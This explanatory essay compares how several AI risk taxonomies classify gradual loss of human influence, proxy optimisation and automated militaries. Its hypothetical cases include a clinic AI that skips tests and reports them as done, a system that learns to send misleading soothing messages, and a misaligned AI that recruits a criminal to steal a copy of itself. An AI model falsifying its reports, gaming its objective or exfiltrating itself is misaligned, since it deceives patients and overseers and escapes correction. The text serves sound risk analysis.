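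Other schemes classify risks by who is responsible. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell first ask whether the technology has a unified creator. If many people built it and none is uniquely accountable, they call the risk "diffusion of responsibility." The other types depend on what the creator expected or intended, and run from AI whose effects on society are bigger or worse than expected, through wilful indifference to harm, to weaponization by criminals or states. Grey and Segerie attribute misuse to people, misalignment to AI systems, and systemic risks to interactions that no single actor intended. Bengio and colleagues also use three groups in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from the wide use of AI across society.

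*The AI risk repository* (2024) describes the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from other publications. The database classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. An outcome counts as intentional if the actor expected it while pursuing a goal, even if the actor did not want it for its own sake.

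Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, replaces single labels with seven dimensions:

- intent
- competency, meaning whether the harm comes from what AI can do or from its failures
- entity, meaning people, AI or both
- polarity, meaning one agent or several
- linearity, meaning a direct path to harm or one with feedback loops
- reach, meaning whether the harm spreads beyond those directly involved
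- order, meaning whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

Two of these schemes now accommodate slow losses of influence better than before. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has a heading on human autonomy, which the 2025 edition lacked. The MIT repository has grown from 777 risks to more than 1,600 and gained a category for risks from interactions among AI systems.

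### Four cases under seven rules

Each mechanism covers cases too different for a single label. In the measurement mechanism, an AI system can go against what its user wants, like the clinic system that skips tests and reports them as done. A user can also go against what society wants, like the company whose obedient system turns away patients with complicated illnesses. In the dependence mechanism, competition may, without anyone planning it, lead institutions to stop needing people, or a ruler may automate his army so that he can ignore citizens.

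Most cells in this table apply a rule to a case that its inventors did not discuss.

| Scheme | System departs from its user's wishes | User departs from society's wishes | Competition ends the need for people | Ruler automates the army to ignore citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Structural if rivals do the same, otherwise perhaps misuse | Structural | Misuse |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment if the system knows, otherwise perhaps a mistake | Structural if rivals do the same, otherwise often no category | Structural | Misuse if the developer objects |
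| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected | Wilful indifference, or diffusion of responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | State weaponization |
| Grey and Segerie | Misalignment | Systemic | Systemic | Misuse, or systemic as a concentration of power |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Systemic | Systemic | Malicious use |
| *The AI risk repository* | AI, intentional or not | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional | Human, intentional |
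| Chin | Single agent, usually unintentional | Depends on the company's motives and rivals | Several agents, unintentional | Single agent, intentional |

The schemes agree most about the loss of influence through competition. They disagree most about the company that turns patients away.

### Is a bad proxy the AI system's fault?

Christiano presents his story as a failure of intent alignment. *What failure looks like* describes its two parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment." When Carl Shulman asked whether companies would deploy such flawed systems, Christiano replied that the story depended on whether people had access to AI that behaves well, not on whether every company avoided flawed systems. An investor with a trustworthy assistant could see through advisers who mislead her, and a voter could get help working out what a law would do. On this view,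 proxies can take over only because people lack reliable help. Christiano later called the catastrophic versions of the story a subset or a framing of "misaligned power-seeking."

However, people choose many of the proxies. Shareholders chose profit and politicians chose crime figures long before machine learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the essay, asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events, because institutions already struggled to pursue anything they could not measure quickly. If an AI system raises profits exactly as its owner asked, it is odd to call it misaligned just because profit is a poor guide to the public good.

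One way to settle particular cases is to imagine replacing the AI system with conscientious employees who try to do what the company wants, and ask whether the harm would remain. They would not skip tests and report them as done, because the resulting scandal would hurt the company, so the AI system's failure to serve its user caused that harm. They would turn away complicated patients if the company wanted them to, so better intent alignment would not remove that harm. By this test, Christiano's label fits the advisers who deceive their own clients but not the corporation that manipulates customers for its owners.

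Even the gap between the system and its user is hard to classify under Shah and colleagues' rule, because misalignment requires the system to know that it is acting against the developer's intent. Suppose a clinic's system has learned from patients' ratings to send soothing messages, without representing anywhere that these mislead people. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include a bias that training has made instinctive, so they could still call this misalignment. On a stricter reading of "know", it would not be misalignment, and it may not fit their category of mistakes either, because mistakes come from a short sequence of outputs and the clinic's system may have soothed patients for years. Grey and Segerie avoid this difficulty by counting specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its instructions but not their purpose, as misalignment whether or not the system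 knows.

A faulty system may also have a structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. Hiring better engineers might have helped, but the pressure on them would have remained. Similarly, a clinic company may give its system a quarterly target because investors would otherwise sell their shares. A better-trained system would stop skipping tests, but the company would still have a reason to choose bad targets.

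### The company that turns patients away

The harm in the ten towns that steer difficult patients to one another is structural under the rule that Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose, because changing one agent barely reduces it. If one mayor stops, each town is spared only 1 of its 10 units of harm. If a single company ran the clinics in all ten towns, its chief executive could remove all 10 units by ending the practice, so the same harm to patients would not be structural.

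The single company does not fit well into Shah and colleagues' scheme. Its system does what the company asks, so the system is not misaligned and has made no mistake. If the developer's terms allow clinics to choose their patients, the company has not gone against the developer's wishes, so there is no misuse. The harm is not structural either, because one company could have prevented it. Shah and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that their areas do not cover everything and can overlap. But the scheme leaves out users who pursue legal goals in ways that harm other people, and these cases matter for the measurement mechanism.

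This fits Critch and Russell's category of wilful indifference, in which creators let their technology cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a goal such as profit. If no one in the company had thought about the patients, negligence would be a better description. David Krueger criticised the older division into accidents and misuse in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk). A commenter took him to mean that much of the danger comes from unintended but negligent events, which would fall between the two categories.

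Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's scheme, replied that "accident" does not excuse anyone when applied to a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggested much more strongly that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A company can therefore benefit from the structural label by saying that competition forced it to turn patients away. That may be true, but someone should check. If a similar company treated every patient and stayed in business, competition did not force the choice.

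### Can a society be misaligned?

Kulveit and colleagues write of a misaligned economy, a misaligned culture and misaligned states, which they can do because they define alignment only by results. But they contrast their scenario with deliberate misuse and with misaligned AI systems that take abrupt, harmful actions. They write that it can arise without any "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs," as long as institutions and individuals follow their local incentives.

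There is a case for calling this misalignment, because the economy would be a powerful system pursuing goals that the people affected by it did not choose, much like a misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Leggett, who describes corporations as machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose." He adds that, where the law is weak, a corporation may even have a legal duty to harm human welfare if this serves its shareholders. If a corporation counts as an artificial agent, then a fully automated one that no longer needs people is a misaligned agent, whatever its software is like. Using the term may also attract alignment researchers to a problem they would otherwise leave to economists.

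But an economy, unlike a misaligned AI system, has no developer who can retrain it. Shah and colleagues expect to counter misalignment with better human judgement of a system's answers, training that extends good behaviour to new situations, and monitoring. None of these would change how much a company gains from replacing its staff. In a footnote, they classify as structural most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment," the problem of making many AI systems serve many people. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise listed worker displacement among the harms that AI could cause without any accident or obvious misuse.

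The structural label would be wrong if the mechanism required AI systems to disobey people, which is close to Tom Davidson's view. If he is right, the scenario in which everyone loses control is mostly misalignment. But if a few owners stay in control while everyone else loses influence, the owners' AI systems may still obey them, and the cause of most people's loss is structural unless the owners planned it.

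Chin uses the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues as the example of gradual loss of control and codes this risk as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. The paper's text says that competency and order vary, but its summary table lists "competent" and "first-order." The text is more convincing about order, because Chin's example of a second-order effect is political instability that follows mass unemployment. A state that stops listening to citizens because it no longer gets its taxes from their wages is likewise a second-order effect.

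It is also strange to code the reach of this risk as "internalized," which means that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved. Residents may lose a clinic because companies in another city automated. Chin's historical parallel is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American shares briefly lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered within half an hour. It shows how, after years of gradual adoption, algorithms can interact in ways their owners did not expect. But disempowerment would last, unlike the crash.

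### When ending dependence becomes misuse

A government can automate its army without wanting to ignore anyone. Officials may fear a rival that already uses autonomous weapons, or want to keep young conscripts out of danger. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, told an interviewer he thought the United States would take this path only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because they were "operating at machine speed." Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote him to show that safety is a political as well as a technical problem. If soldiers lose the power to refuse an order as a side effect of such competition, the loss is structural.

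Ending dependence on people becomes misuse when someone uses AI on purpose to escape the people who could restrain him. Suppose a supplier offers a ruler two automated forces that cost the same and are equally effective against foreign enemies, but one requires local officers to approve any operation inside the country. If the ruler chooses the other because officers might refuse to fire on protesters, his aim is to end his dependence on them. This would be misuse even if he never ordered it to fire, because he has removed a protection that people had.

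Real purchases rarely offer such a clear choice, and a ruler can justify either force as national defence. Outsiders could look at which controls he removes. A government that automates air defence but keeps human riot police can more credibly claim to be preparing for war than one that automates the police in its own capital first.

A ruler may also inherit an automated army and only later notice that it has no soldiers who could disobey him. If he then uses it to repress citizens, the repression is misuse, but the earlier automation was a structural risk. A law against repression passed after the automation would come too late if only soldiers could have enforced it.

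Shah and colleagues' rule requires a user to act against the developer's intent for a case to count as misuse. Oddly, this excludes a state laboratory that designs an AI system to suppress protests and then uses it that way. The definition suits a company that wants to stop customers from abusing its product, but it was never meant for cases where the developer is the abuser. Critch and Russell classify the same case as state weaponization. Chin compares AI surveillance that helps authoritarian regimes to chemical and biological attacks, in which a person uses a capable system as planned.

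Grey and Segerie put misuse by states in one category and the concentration of power in another, and both could apply to a ruler who automates his police. To choose between them, we can ask whether replacing the ruler would remove the danger. If his likely successor would keep the automated police because it makes any government secure, punishing him would not restore citizens' influence, and concentration of power is the better category. Misuse fits better if the successor would disband it, since the danger then came mainly from the ruler himself.

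### Wei Dai's question

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Wei Dai listed five other ways in which AI could lead to disaster. Two of them led to a disagreement about how to categorize them. In one, AI-produced propaganda makes everybody effectively insane. In the other, AI-run companies gain from merging because AI systems can coordinate better than people. Some countries then let a single AI system run their whole economy to stay competitive, and it eventually turns on humanity.

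Christiano classified the merging companies as a risk factor that would make his own story worse, and the propaganda as a different problem, not in itself related to intent alignment. Wei Dai would have classified them the other way around, because he thought propaganda was an extreme case of optimizing for what people can measure, and that the advantages of merging would remain even if someone solved intent alignment. He then asked what should follow from the choice of category, including whether people should do anything differently. Christiano did not reply to that question in the thread.

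A category should tell us who has to act and what would work. By that standard, the two examples divide differently from how either man divided them. If a platform wants to inform its users but its system spreads propaganda because this gets more clicks, the developer can fix the system. If a government orders the propaganda, the developer can refuse to serve that government. If every platform spreads it because users leave the calmer ones, a rule has to bind them all. Similarly, developers can work to ensure that a merged AI system does not turn on people, but only governments can decide how far companies may merge. Christiano did note that solving intent alignment might help people build AI that addresses the problems he had set apart from it.

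The same question shows what each label would mean for the two mechanisms.

| Label | Who has to act | Remedies | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | AI developers | Better judgement of answers in training, monitoring, limits on access | Users with harmful goals, and institutions that no longer need people |
| Misuse | Developers, regulators and courts | Checks on customers, restricted access, penalties | Law-abiding users whose choices add up to harm |
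| Structural risk | Legislators and groups of governments | Shared rules, liability, treaties | Faults in particular systems |

Treating the dependence mechanism as misuse would catch very few of the organisations that drive it, because a hospital that wants to cut its staff, for example, would pass any check on customers. Treating it as misalignment would make AI developers responsible for it, but they cannot set tax policy or decide how many officials a ministry employs. Conversely, it would be a mistake to treat a clinic system that falsifies its records as a structural problem, because that would mean waiting years for legislation when the developer could fix the system within weeks.

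The label also affects which experts people consult. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that those who worried about misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology, which has long dealt with dangerous knowledge, while those who worried about accidents looked to engineers. They wanted to include social scientists and historians too, because they study how wars or segregation can arise without anyone necessarily wanting them. A team of only engineers and security specialists might never ask why states built schools, a question that matters for understanding what happens when states stop depending on people.

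Structural remedies are the hardest to put in place. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list four requirements: a common definition of the problem, agreement on what counts as a violation, technical means of checking compliance, and the political means to punish violators. The main obstacle within a country tends to be that regulators lack money and expertise, while between countries it is that no authority stands above them all.

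With the dependence mechanism, it is hard to decide where to draw the line. Kulveit and colleagues list as open questions how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie. A treaty could ban fully autonomous police, but it would be much harder to say what share of a tax office's decisions people must make. Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that only limit AI's influence, such as a ban on AI systems owning property, to be mostly stopgaps. They also propose measures to strengthen people's position, including AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests at the speed of other AI systems.

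Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. As Chin recounts, scientists suggested in 1974 that refrigerants could destroy ozone, and governments signed the treaty in 1987. But the treaty restricted particular chemicals that manufacturers could replace with substitutes. An agreement to keep institutions dependent on people would have to restrict something almost every employer has a reason to want, and its members would pay the cost every year.

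### One story with two labels

Many AI scenarios need more than one label. Suppose a country automates its tax offices because neighbouring countries have cut their costs that way. The new system meets its collection target by pursuing people who do not know how to appeal. A minister then notices that the office no longer employs anyone who would refuse an improper order, and he has the system audit his opponents. The loss of the officials is structural, the targeting of taxpayers who do not know how to appeal is misalignment if the ministry did not want it, and the political audits are misuse. A single label would overlook the people who could have acted on the other two problems.

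Shah and colleagues expect such mixtures, such as a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself. They recommend starting with the safeguards for each area involved, and they leave remedies for particular combinations to later work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns against combining different causes in a single equation. It distinguishes misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, because they may require different safeguards even when they interact.

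However, adding labels is easy and can become meaningless. Nearly every accident has some structural cause, such as a tight budget or an impatient manager. If that were enough to make a risk structural, every risk would be structural and the word would distinguish nothing. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, makes a similar point. One could reserve the term for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but the category would then have vague boundaries. A second label is worth adding only if it identifies a remedy, or someone who can act, that the first label would have left out. For the company that skips tests because of its quarterly target, "structural" is worth adding if a rule on how companies report earnings would reduce the pressure. The label adds nothing useful if the company simply bought a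 bad system.

Applying several labels to a mechanism can also reveal remedies that work against each other. If developers make AI systems more reliable, a ministry can hand over work it would not have trusted to a system that falsified records. Progress against misalignment could then speed up the end of dependence on people. But Shah and colleagues point out that techniques for aligning models to any chosen target would let regulators hold those models to rules too vague to write as code. For example, a regulator could require a clinic's system to treat patients fairly, instead of counting how many it turns away. The same techniques would help both a ministry that wants to do without its staff and a legislature that wants to protect the public, so their effect on the dependence mechanism depends partly on whether the ministry or the legislature acts first.
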